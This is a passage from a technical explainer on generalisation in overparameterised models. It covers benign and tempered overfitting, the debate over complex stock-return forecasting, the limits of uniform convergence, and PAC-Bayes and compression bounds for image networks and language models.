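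The tail also shrinks the weights on the strong directions, because it acts like a ridge penalty equal to its total variance. In the example, the penalty is 10 and each strong direction has a sum of squares of about 1,000 over the training set, so the fit keeps 1,000/1,010, or about 99%, of each strong weight. If the tail's total variance were 1,000, the fit would keep half. A benign tail therefore needs many directions but little total variance. In a bound from *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), the error from this shrinkage depends on the norm of the true weights times √(V/n), where V is the tail's total variance.

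The table compares three regression problems, each with 1,000 examples and 100,010 normally distributed features. The noise has variance 1 and the signal has variance 5, so always predicting zero would give an excess error of 5. I calculated the figures from the formulas above, not from a fitted dataset.

| Tail directions that vary | Location of the signal | Approximate excess error |
|---|---|---|
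| 100,000, equally | Strong directions | 0.02 |
| 2,000 equally, the rest hardly at all | Strong directions | 1.0 |
| 100,000, equally | Tail | 5.0 |

The first fit is nearly perfect, while the third is no better than predicting zero. Yet a linear classifier with an intercept has a VC dimension of 100,011 on any of these feature sets. The VC dimension depends on which labellings are possible, so it doesn't reflect how much each feature varies or which features carry the signal.

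### Which features have a benign tail?

Bartlett and colleagues found that benign overfitting is rare when there are infinitely many features with fixed variances. Among variances of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), only those with α = 1 and β greater than 1 allow it. The sum of the variances is infinite if they fall more slowly, and the tail has too few effective directions if they fall faster.

Overfitting is more easily benign when the number of features is large but finite. Suppose the variances fall exponentially, which is normally much too fast for benign overfitting, and we add a little independent noise to every feature. The overfitting becomes benign if there are many more features than examples and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. This fits Skurichina and Duin's finding that adding pure-noise features can improve a model at the peak.

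The theorem assumes that the rotated features are independent and rarely take extreme values, so it does not apply directly to neural networks. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) covers other norms, which are ways of measuring the size of the weights. Its conditions for the usual norm match the earlier ones, but for some others, such as the sum of absolute weights, Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can give very different results.

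A similar effect occurs in classification. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2022) studies when every training example becomes a support vector, which makes the support vector machine the same as the minimum-norm fit to the labels. With independent normal features, this happens at around 2n ln n features, or about 14,000 for 1,000 examples. The bound that Cortes and Vapnik used, the number of support vectors divided by n, is then 100%. Margin bounds are also uninformative, although the classifier can still predict well. *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2021) proves a related limit for regression bounds based on the learned weights.

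### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

The examples above let the number of features grow with the sample. In practice, we often collect more data while the inputs stay the same. Mallinar and colleagues classified training methods by what happens to their test error in that case, as n tends to infinity:

| Class | Limit of the test error | Kernel example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible | Gaussian kernel with a fixed ridge penalty |
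| Tempered | Higher, but finite and better than guessing | Laplace kernel, exact fit |
| Catastrophic | Infinite for regression, random guessing for classification | Gaussian kernel, exact fit |

The ridge example does not fit the noise exactly. An exact fit can be harmless if we predict a weighted average of the training labels, where each label's weight becomes infinite at its own training point. The prediction then jumps to each noisy label but quickly returns to the average of the neighbouring labels.

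For exact kernel fits, the class depends on how fast the variances of the kernel's features fall. Mallinar and colleagues calculated that if the variances fall as k^(−α), with α greater than 1, the squared test error tends to ασ², of which σ² is unavoidable. The excess does not disappear with more data because the effective rank r_k is about k/(α − 1), so it reaches n only when k is about (α − 1)n. The cut-off k* therefore grows in proportion to n, and k*/n does not shrink.

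For the Laplace kernel with m inputs, α is 1 + 1/m, so the excess error is about σ²/m. With 10 inputs, that is 10% of the noise variance. The Gaussian kernel's variances fall faster than any power of k, which leads to catastrophic overfitting.

The formula treats the kernel's features as independent normal variables, so its constants are sometimes wrong. With one input variable, the Laplace fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring training points. Averaging the squared error along such a line gives an excess of ⅔σ², whereas the formula gives σ², though the fit is tempered in both cases.

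Overfitting is called "catastrophic" based on what happens as the sample size goes to infinity, so the harm may appear only in very large samples. Belkin and colleagues' Gaussian kernel performed well on MNIST with noisy labels. In Mallinar and colleagues' experiments with pure noise, the error began to diverge at larger sample sizes when the data had more input dimensions.

### Limits of kernel interpolation

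A method is consistent if its test error approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows. Several results show that exact fits with common kernels are not consistent when the number of input variables is fixed and the labels are noisy. *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (2018) proved this for the Laplace kernel with an odd number of input variables, and *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) extended the result to other kernels. The survey *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes an exception in which adding a narrow spike to a kernel can make an exact fit consistent, because the spike fits the noise near each training point.

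More input dimensions reduce the harm from fitting noise, but the number required can be very large. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a result for two-layer networks that learn a constant label from n examples, some with flipped labels. The overfitting is benign when the number of input dimensions is at least of order n² ln n, which is about seven million for 1,000 examples if we ignore constants. With one input dimension, the overfitting is only tempered.

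Many inputs also make the signal harder to learn. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are rotationally invariant, meaning that applying the same rotation to two data points doesn't change the kernel's value. In *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021) proved that when the effective number of inputs grows as a power of n, these kernels can consistently learn only low-degree polynomials. This limit holds even without noise, with or without a ridge penalty.

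A polynomial in 100 inputs can have 5,151 terms up to degree 2 and 176,851 up to degree 3. A rotationally invariant kernel does not favor terms that involve one particular input, so 10,000 examples may be enough to learn a quadratic but are far too few for a general cubic. Donhauser and colleagues fitted 100 noiseless examples of a sine wave that depended on a single input. As they added irrelevant inputs, the fitted curve flattened into a straight line. They recommend building prior knowledge into the kernel, such as that only a few inputs matter.

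### Forecasting the stock market from 12 months of data

Economists disagree about whether very large models can find a signal in stock returns, which are extremely noisy. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024) that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. They started with 15 predictors of the US market's monthly return, including the dividend-price ratio and the previous month's return, and expanded them into up to 12,000 random Fourier features. Their shortest training window was 12 months, which gave the largest model 1,000 features per training example. Each month, they set their investment in the market in proportion to the forecast.

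Performance generally improved with more features, even with minimal regularisation. The largest unregularised model earned returns that exposure to the market did not explain, with a t-statistic of 2.8 (values above about 2 are conventionally significant). *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, in a discussion-paper version, attributed much of the gain to the model's ability to predict recessions. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) reports that adding features stops helping at about 50 features per example.

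Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, replicated the result but argued that the model learns almost nothing from its 12 training returns. With so many features, the forecast is a weighted average of those returns, and the weights depend on how closely each past month's predictors resemble the current ones. Predictors such as the dividend-price ratio change slowly, so the most recent months usually get the largest weights. When the predictors are volatile, past months look less similar and all the weights shrink. The model therefore produces a momentum strategy, which invests more after recent gains, but with smaller positions in volatile periods.

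Nagel built a simple version of this strategy that weights the latest return by 12/78, the one before it by 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the average variance of the predictors. The part of its returns that the market didn't explain had a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the 12,000-feature model on the same unstandardised returns. After accounting for the simple strategy as well as the market, the 12,000-feature model's t-statistic fell to 0.9.

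Two further tests support this explanation. Nagel altered the returns so that losses tended to follow gains. The model still put positive weights on recent returns and lost money relative to the market benchmark. Nagel also randomised the predictors in a way that removed most of their information about returns but kept their persistence and changing volatility. The model performed almost as well as with the original predictors.

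### The replies and later tests

At least six papers had challenged the finding by August 2025, as Brown (2025) notes in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*. Buncic objected that the benefit of complexity disappears if we average the forecasts over many random draws of the features before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging many small models effectively creates a large one, according to Nagel.

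Kelly and Malamud's full response, *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), said that the criticisms have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. It distinguished a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity and discussed how complex models learn from small samples. According to *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Kelly and Malamud also argued that strategies based on the predictors' volatility describe the model better than Nagel's strategy does. But the simplest of these strategies does not use past returns, so if it describes the model well, that supports Nagel's view that the model learns little from them.

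Guo and colleagues repeated the forecasts with an intercept and with features centred on their averages, which the original study had left out. They compared the model with a strategy that invests in proportion to the average return over the past 12 months. The table gives Sharpe ratios, which divide a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate by its standard deviation:

| Period | Holding the market | 12-month average | 12,000 features, unregularised |
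|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The model's squared forecasting error was 1 to 2% higher than that of the 12-month average. After accounting for the market and the average, its remaining returns were not significant in any period. Guo and colleagues also paired the returns with predictors from other, randomly chosen periods. A model that used the correctly matched predictors and chose its penalty by cross-validation had a lower Sharpe ratio than about two-thirds of the mismatched versions.

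The tests did find double descent, but it can occur without any signal. If the features carry no information about returns, all the excess error comes from amplified noise, and it falls towards zero as features are added above the threshold. The forecast then approaches the historical average. A falling error curve may therefore mean only that the model is adding less noise to the forecast. The tests don't prove that returns are unpredictable, since a weak signal would be hard to detect in such noisy data.

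Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, calculated how strong the signal must be for ridge regression on random features to beat a forecast of zero. If the penalty is too small, no signal is strong enough. A larger penalty can reduce the required strength if the signal is not spread evenly over all directions. The signal must be stronger if the relationship between predictors and returns changes after training. Portfolios that used the calculated minimum penalty did substantially better than a strategy based on short-term reversals in returns. This does not contradict Guo and colleagues' finding, because their benchmark was the 12-month average.

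## Are the bounds merely loose, or is the method of proof at fault?

Norm-based bounds for neural networks can rise as training data are added, even while the test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, blamed uniform convergence itself. They gave examples in which its usual two-sided form fails however carefully we choose the hypothesis class. Other researchers have found ways around the argument, mostly in linear regression.

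### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks of depth five, with 1,024 units per layer, on MNIST subsets of different sizes. They stopped when the output for the correct digit exceeded every other output by at least 10 on 99% of the training images, so the margin was about the same each time. They then evaluated two published bounds. Leaving out factors that don't depend on n, both have roughly the form

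(product of the layers' spectral norms) × (distance the weights moved during training) / (margin × √n).

Unlike VC bounds, which fall as 1/√n, these bounds rose as n^0.68, while the test error fell as n^(−0.43). With 16 times as much data, the test error would fall to less than a third of its former value and the bounds would grow more than sixfold. The bounds rose because the product of the layers' spectral norms (a layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch an input) grew roughly in proportion to n and the distance grew at least as fast as n^0.4, which together outweighed the √n in the denominator.

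The result depends on how the networks are trained. Nagarajan and Kolter updated the weights of these networks after every image. When they used batches of 32 images instead, the bounds fell as n^(−0.23), more slowly than the test error, which fell as n^(−0.44). With the training set fixed at 16,384 images, increasing the batch size lowered the bounds by about a factor of 100, while the test error rose slightly. So the bounds do not always grow with more data, but they followed the test error poorly when either the training set size or the batch size changed.

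### Reversing the noise

Better proofs might remove this growth. But Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear classification problem, with a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, to show that better proofs cannot fix some failures.

Suppose the newcomer tastes n = 1,000 papayas and takes 1,000,001 measurements of each. The first measurement is the signal, equal to 2/√n for a tasty papaya and −2/√n for an untasty one. The other D = 1,000,000 are noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so their squares add up to about 32 for each papaya.

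The classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds the measurements of each tasty papaya to the weights and subtracts those of the others. The signal weight becomes 2√n. The noise weights become a sum of 1,000 noise vectors, one from each papaya, with signs given by the labels.

The table shows the classifier's output multiplied by the true label, so a positive total means a correct answer. The noise from other papayas has a standard deviation of 32√(n/D), or about 1.

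| Papaya | Signal | Its own noise | Noise from other papayas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | none | about ±1 | about 4 |
| In the training set | 4 | +32 | about ±1 | about 36 |
| In the training set, with noise reversed | 4 | −32 | about ±1 | about −28 |

A new papaya's noise is almost at right angles to the noise weights, so the signal determines the prediction, and the classifier errs on only about one new papaya in 26,000. It also gets every training papaya right. But if we reverse the sign of every noise measurement in the training set and leave the signals and labels unchanged, the same classifier gets all 1,000 papayas wrong.

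The newcomer was as likely to collect the reversed training set as the original, because normal noise with mean 0 is as likely to take any value as its negative.

A two-sided uniform bound must limit how far training error can be above or below test error for every rule in the class, on at least a fraction 1 − δ of samples. We can make the class as small as possible by discarding a fraction δ of samples and keeping only the rules that training returns on the rest, and we can even require all those rules to have tiny test errors. But if δ is below one quarter, some sample and its reverse both remain. The rule learned from the original sample has a test error near 0 but gets every point in the reverse wrong, so the bound must be close to 1. This would not follow if each rule could have its own set of discarded samples, but uniform convergence allows only one set for all rules.

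The margin bound from earlier fails here too. The weights have a norm of about 6√n, so the margin is about 6/√n, and the main term 2R/(γ√n) is 1.9 no matter how many papayas the newcomer tastes.

This theorem excludes only two-sided bounds. A guarantee of good performance needs only a one-sided bound, on how far test error can exceed training error. The example here doesn't rule out such a bound, because the rule does badly on a sample but well on new papayas. The distinction is of limited help in practice, because the standard proofs control both directions. The VC bound derived earlier is one-sided, but its proof relies on the Rademacher complexity, which limits the difference between training and test error in both directions and is therefore close to 1 here. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the same is true of PAC-Bayes bounds, although researchers usually state them as one-sided.

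### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network trained in the ordinary way. The task was to tell which of two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, a point was on. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,096 and 65,536 points, again until it classified 99% of them with a margin of 10. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

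They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. Because the points are spread evenly over each sphere, the moved set is as typical a sample as the original. The network misclassified all of it, even at the largest sample sizes. Plots showed that this happened because the decision boundary bulged near each training point, far enough to put both spheres on the same side, although it usually ran between the spheres near a random new point.

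No coordinate is pure noise in this problem, and there are more examples than dimensions. Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that large networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training points. The simplicity would explain why the networks generalise, while the irregularities would make uniform convergence fail. They did not prove this for networks trained on real images, and noted that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

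### Bounds that depend only on the fitted model

Bartlett and Long objected that the example concerns the wrong kind of failure. To show that a learned rule is good, we only have to show that bad rules rarely do well on the training data, but in the example a good rule does badly. Their own theorem applies to upper bounds on error, however we prove those bounds.

"Failures of Model-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-Norm Interpolation" considers bounds on the excess error of least-norm regression that are calculated only from the fitted weights, the sample size n and the confidence level. Each bound must be valid for every distribution without heavy tails. It must also meet the mild condition that increasing n by up to a factor of two worsens the bound by at most a constant factor. For any such bound, there are well-behaved distributions on which the actual excess error is very probably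 at most a constant times 1/√n, yet for most values of n the bound exceeds a fixed positive number at least half the time.

The proof compares two islands. On the first, every papaya is different and overfitting is benign. The second has only 2,000 kinds of papaya, which we pick at random from the papayas on the first. The newcomer's sweetness scores contain noise of variance σ² on both islands.

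Suppose the newcomer tastes 1,000 papayas on the second island. About 30% of the 2,000 kinds will appear exactly once. For each of these kinds, the least-norm fit predicts the recorded score, including its noise. If the newcomer tastes one of these kinds again, the new score has its own separate noise, so the expected squared difference between the prediction and the new score is 2σ² instead of σ². The excess error, averaged over the whole island, is therefore at least 0.3σ².

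The fit depends only on which kinds appeared and the average score for each. Bartlett and Long adjusted the noise on the first island to imitate this averaging, so that fitted models from the two islands have the same distribution. Someone who knows only the weights and the number of papayas can't tell which island they came from. A bound that is valid on the second island must be large, so it must also be large on the first, where the fit is nearly perfect. (The newcomer's 1,000 tastings on the second island cover only about 790 kinds and so correspond to about 790 tastings on the first, which is why the theorem needs the condition on sample size.)

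The theorem does not cover bounds that also use the training error or the noise level. On the second island, the newcomer tastes some kinds more than once and records different scores for the same kind, so no rule can fit every score. The training error is then above zero, while on the first island it is zero. A bound that uses the training error could therefore be large on one island and small on the other.

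### A nearby rule without the noise

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, proposed applying uniform convergence to a simpler rule that behaves much like the learned one. If h is the learned rule and s is this surrogate, then

gap of h = (test error of h − test error of s) + (gap of s) + (training error of s − training error of h).

Uniform convergence has to bound only the middle term.

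For the papayas with a million noise measurements, a natural surrogate for the learned rule keeps the signal weight and sets the others to zero. Only two such surrogates are possible, one for each sign of the weight, so by the union bound the surrogate's training and test errors differ by at most 0.043 with 95% confidence. The surrogate and the learned rule both have zero training error, and their test errors differ by about 0.00004. The learned rule's test error is therefore at most about 0.043, although a two-sided bound applied directly to that rule must be close to 1.

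Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this trimmed classifier and objected that a bound on it would not fully explain why the original works. The decomposition only partly answers this objection, because we still have to show separately that the noise weights hardly affect predictions on new papayas, and uniform convergence does not help show this.

The proof for regression is split in the same way. Negrea and colleagues chose as their surrogate the least-norm fit to the same examples with the label noise removed. They proved that uniform convergence holds for these surrogates under the conditions for benign overfitting. (They had originally claimed slightly weaker conditions, but Alexander Tsigler found an error.) They relied on an earlier direct calculation by Bartlett, Long and colleagues for the effect of the noise on new predictions.

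Negrea and colleagues also devised an artificial example in which the surrogate discards part of the data. Suppose each input is a string of 100 bits, and its label depends on whether more than half of them are 1s. The learned rule is wrong only on the opposites of its 1,000 training strings, where every bit is flipped. It therefore errs on at most 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings. But a sample made up of those opposites is as likely as the original, and the rule gets every string in it wrong, so a two-sided bound on the learned rules fails.

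The surrogate discards the first 20 bits of each training string and redraws them at random for every prediction. It then gets any particular opposite wrong only about once in a million predictions, and the bound on the learned rule's expected gap is about 1.4%. Discarding more makes uniform convergence easier to prove, but if the surrogate discarded everything, it would no longer depend on the sample, and the formula would merely restate that the learned rule's expected gap equals itself.

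### Only rules with zero training error

The reversed samples are a problem because a two-sided bound must cover rules that do badly on the training data, even though training on those data would never return them. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, suggested applying the bound only to rules that fit the sample exactly. This idea is old in learning theory and also gives the VC bound its faster d/n rate.

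They studied regression with a fixed number of signal features and an unlimited number of junk features, where the junk features' total variance is small compared with n. As n grows, the error of the least-norm fit approaches σ², the lowest possible error. But the largest difference between training and test error, among all rules with norm no larger than the fit's, grows without limit.

Restricting the class to the rules that training typically returns is not enough either, because the largest two-sided difference between sample error and test error is still at least 3σ². Suppose there is no signal and the labels are pure noise. If we train on the sample with the signs of its junk features reversed, the learned rule predicts −y for each original example with label y. Its squared error on the original sample is (2y)², which averages 4σ², while its test error is only σ².

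Zhou and colleagues obtained the right answer when they considered only exact fits. Among exact fits with a norm of at most α times the minimum, the largest test error tends to α²σ². An exact fit whose norm is 10% above the minimum therefore has a test error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. This guarantee requires both a small norm and zero training error.

Such a bound is useful for noisy data only if its constant factor is 1, which is needed to show that the error approaches σ². An earlier result for general distributions had the right form but included a factor of 200,000 log³n.

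In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler and colleagues proved a bound with this constant for normally distributed features in general. With high probability, every exact fit with a norm of at most B satisfies

test error ≤ (1 + c) × B²V/n,

where V is the total variance of the features outside a few strong directions, and c is a correction that shrinks as the sample and the tail's effective rank grow. B must be at least the norm of the true weights.

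We can try this on the earlier regression problem with ten strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, where n is 1,000, V is 10 and σ² is 1. The fitted weights have a squared norm of about 105, of which 100 comes from fitting the noise. Without the correction, the bound is 105 × 10/1,000, or 1.05, and the actual test error is about 1.02. But with the constants that Koehler and colleagues prove, the theorem applies only when there are more than 40,000 examples.

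The bound can also be useless where overfitting is not benign. If all features have equal variance, B²V/n is at least r² + σ²q/(q − 1), where r² is the signal strength and q is the ratio of features to examples. That is always more than r² + σ², the error from predicting zero.

Koehler and colleagues also used the method to prove a new result. They showed that an exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights can also approach the lowest possible error on noisy data, but the number of features has to grow faster than exponentially with n. They left other feature distributions and deep networks as open problems.

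Koehler and colleagues argue that their bound does not contradict Bartlett and Long, who rule out only bounds that can't take into account that the training error is zero. It also does not contradict Nagarajan and Kolter, because a reversed sample is harmless if the bound covers only rules that fit the sample at hand.

### The exact gap in random-feature models

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, calculated how much this restriction helps for random nonlinear features. They assumed that the true pattern was linear in the m inputs and that n, m and the number of features N grew in proportion. They compared the minimum-norm fit's test error with two uniform bounds over rules whose squared norm was at most a fixed multiple of the minimum (1.5 in their plots).

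The table gives growth rates for N much larger than n and m, which they inferred from their exact formulas. Here ρ is n/m, the number of examples per input.

| Quantity | Noisy labels | No noise |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap among all rules in the norm limit | grows as ρ^(1/2) | falls as ρ^(−1/2) |
| Largest test error among exact fits in the norm limit | stays a constant amount above the noise | falls as ρ^(−1) |
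| Test error of the minimum-norm fit | approaches the noise level, with an excess that falls as ρ^(−1) | falls as ρ^(−2) |

With noisy labels, the classical bound becomes vacuous because the squared norm needed for an exact fit grows in proportion to ρ. A bound restricted to exact fits stays finite but never approaches the noise level. Without noise, both bounds tend to zero, but much more slowly than the actual error. If ρ increases a hundredfold, the classical bound falls by a factor of 10, the bound on exact fits by a factor of 100 and the actual error by a factor of 10,000.

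As N grows, all three quantities fall towards their limits at the same rate, 1/N. Unlike a VC bound, both therefore correctly predict that more features reduce the test error in this model.

The constant difference with noisy labels may come from the choice of norm limit rather than from uniform convergence. In Zhou and colleagues' model, allowing squared norms up to 1.5 times the minimum also gives a bound of 1.5σ² instead of σ². Koehler and colleagues point out that the difference might vanish if the limit approached the minimum, a case that Yang and colleagues did not study.

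### Can any bound be tight everywhere?

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar and colleagues took up the more general question of whether any bound can be uniformly tight. They call a bound uniformly tight if, with high probability, it is valid and exceeds the true test error by at most some small ε, for every training algorithm and every distribution that some rule in the class labels perfectly. They proved that no bound can be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting, which they define as one where no algorithm can reliably learn from n examples when the distribution is drawn at random from a given list. Any class whose VC dimension is much larger than n meets this definition.

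Suppose an island has 2,000 equally common kinds of papaya, and a coin toss decided whether each kind is tasty. The hypothesis class contains every possible labelling of the kinds. Two newcomers each taste 1,000 random papayas and choose a rule that fits what they tasted. The first chooses a rule they had always favoured, which happens to be the true one, so their test error is zero. The second tosses a coin to label each untasted kind. About 61% of kinds remain untasted, so the second newcomer's test error is about 30%.

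In both cases, the rule matches the notes and looks like coin tosses everywhere else. The notes and the rule have the same joint distribution for the lucky newcomer as for the guessing one, so no formula that uses only the notes and the rule can tell the two newcomers apart. Any estimate of the test error from such a formula must be wrong by at least 15 percentage points for one of them about half the time. In general, if n is at most half the VC dimension, the estimate must be wrong by about 12.5 points or more.

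This theorem shows that no bound can be uniformly tight if it depends only on the training set, the learned rule and the hypothesis class. Gastpar and colleagues include VC, Rademacher, norm and margin bounds among these, as well as PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior. They acknowledge that other researchers may classify some of these bounds differently.

Knowing the training algorithm helps in this example, because we would then know which newcomer was guessing. But a second theorem shows that if an algorithm learns some part of a sufficiently rich class well, no bound for it can be tight on all distributions, even one that uses a complete description of the algorithm.

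Parity functions are an example. Each one outputs 1 if the number of 1s in certain positions of a bit string is odd, and 0 otherwise. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a learned one is right on either all strings or half of them. When there are fewer examples than bits, more than one parity function can fit the sample. Gastpar and colleagues considered algorithms that return a function from a favoured set whenever one fits the sample. Such an algorithm is right if the true function is in that set, but a favoured function may also fit the sample when the true one is outside the set. For any estimate of the test error, there is therefore a distribution on which the estimate is wrong by at least 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 14%. In a similar problem with 11 labels, the estimate is wrong by at least 45 percentage points more than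 40% of the time.

These theorems don't apply if we state the distributions on which a bound is meant to be tight, as Koehler and colleagues do by assuming normally distributed features. They also don't apply if we make an assumption about the algorithm which implies that it can't learn any of the subclasses that cause the problem. Testing on held-out data is also exempt, because it uses information from outside the training set.

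Uniform tightness is a demanding standard, since a bound can fail it and still be close to the true error for a particular network trained on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues accept that some researchers will not consider it important. They prove that no formula of these kinds can be accurate for every algorithm and distribution.

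## Which bounds give informative numbers for large models?

A bound can give a useful figure for a particular network, even though no bound can be accurate for every algorithm and distribution. The best of these bounds use a separate penalty for each rule, smaller for rules with shorter descriptions, instead of one penalty for the whole class. They guarantee that some image classifiers, and language models with up to 70 billion parameters, do better than random guessing. For images, testing on held-out data still gives a much tighter figure.

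### Sharing out the failure probability

The union bound for M rules allowed each rule the same failure probability, δ/M, but the shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing any data, we can choose a prior P, which gives each rule h a weight P(h) such that the weights add up to at most 1. We then allow rule h a failure probability of δP(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ, so by Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

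gap ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Equal weights of 1/M give the earlier bound, but unequal weights also work for an infinite list of rules. Suppose the newcomer lists the rules from simplest to most complex and gives the kth rule a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). With 1,000 papayas and 95% confidence, the penalty is 0.043 for the first rule and 0.124 for the millionth. If only a rule far down the list fits the papayas, the newcomer gets a weak but valid guarantee.

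### File size in place of class size

Suppose we store each rule as a file, in a format fixed in advance where no file is the beginning of another. If we give a rule h with a file of ℓ bits the weight P(h) = 2^(−ℓ), the weights add up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) is ℓ ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. If the format doesn't show where each file ends, recording the length adds about 2 ln ℓ. Neither the VC dimension nor the number of parameters appears in the bound.

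Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed a LeNet-5 network trained on 60,000 MNIST digits to 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,040 bits. For that size, the formula gives a penalty of 0.133 with 95% confidence. Using a sharper inequality for low error rates, they bounded the test error itself at 11.6%.

To make the file so small, they trained only a short vector w. They set the network's weights to θ₀ + Aw, where θ₀ is a random set of starting weights and A is a large random matrix. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate θ₀ and A, so the file only has to contain w. They also rounded each entry of w to one of a few values and gave the most common values the shortest codes. The previous best compression bound for MNIST was 46%, with a 6.23-kilobyte file.

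A short file is very unlikely to fit random labels. There are at most 2^ℓ files of ℓ bits or fewer, so the probability that any of them reproduces n coin-toss labels is at most 2^(ℓ−n). A rule that fits 10,000 such labels will almost certainly need nearly 10,000 bits, which makes the penalty about 0.59 and the bound vacuous. The bound can therefore be informative for a network trained on true labels and vacuous for the same network trained on random labels, which can't happen with a VC bound. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, all their bounds rose to 100%.

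### Distributions over rules

A PAC-Bayes bound applies the same idea to a distribution Q over rules. For every prediction, we draw a rule at random from Q, so the training and test errors are averages over Q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules drawn from Q, replaces ln(1/P(h)). With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

gap ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(2(n − 1))).

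This helps with networks because their weights are continuous, and a continuous prior gives any exact value probability zero. Suppose the prior for one weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training sets that weight to 0.5. If the network works equally well with nearby values, we can choose a normal Q with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, which adds 1.9 to the divergence. If the weight has to be accurate to about 0.001, Q needs a standard deviation of about 0.001, which adds 6.5. A weight whose distribution is the same under Q as under the prior adds nothing.

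Dziugaite and Roy used this method in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* to compute the first informative bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They started from the two-class digit networks described earlier, then adjusted the mean and variance of every weight by gradient descent to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound. The resulting bounds on test error ranged from 16% to 22%, whereas VC bounds are already vacuous for a network with 72 units in its first hidden layer. Held-out data gave a bound of about 3%.

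The PAC-Bayes guarantee covers a network that redraws all its weights for every prediction, so it does not directly apply to the trained network with its weights fixed.

### From digits to photographs

Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for harder image datasets. The table gives their bounds on test error for two kinds of prior:

| Dataset | Random guessing | Prior fixed before seeing any data | Prior trained on part of the data |
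|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 digits) | about 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

For the bounds in the last column, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on part of the data, centred the prior on it, and computed the bound from the remaining images. This is valid because the prior does not depend on those images. But almost all the learning took place in the first stage, and the final network was nearly the same as the centre of the prior. This made the divergence close to zero and the bound little more than Hoeffding's inequality applied to held-out images. Lotfi and colleagues argue that only priors fixed in advance help to explain generalisation, so the relevant figure for CIFAR-10 is 58.2%.

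Those looser bounds still reflected some real differences between networks. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, compressed better and had a lower bound than a plain network that also had 500,000 parameters. When the pixels were shuffled, which destroys the local patterns that such filters detect, the convolutional network had the higher bound. However, the bounds favoured networks with fewer parameters, although larger ones usually generalise better.

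### Documents and tokens

A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. This loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved this by mixing the model's predictions with uniform guessing. If there are V possible tokens and uniform guessing has weight α in the mixture, every token gets a probability of at least α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α) bits.

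The tokens in a document depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues used whole documents, sampled independently, as their examples. Because language models have far more parameters than training documents, only extreme compression gives an informative bound. The team trained a compressed version of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, and proved that its average loss on new documents is at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. They also proved that the model's first choice is wrong for at most 96.4% of tokens, compared with 99.99% for guessing.

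The compressed model's measured loss was 10.53 bits, so the bound was fairly tight. An ordinary GPT-2 small had a lower loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous. The guarantee covers only the compressed model, which often produced ungrammatical text.

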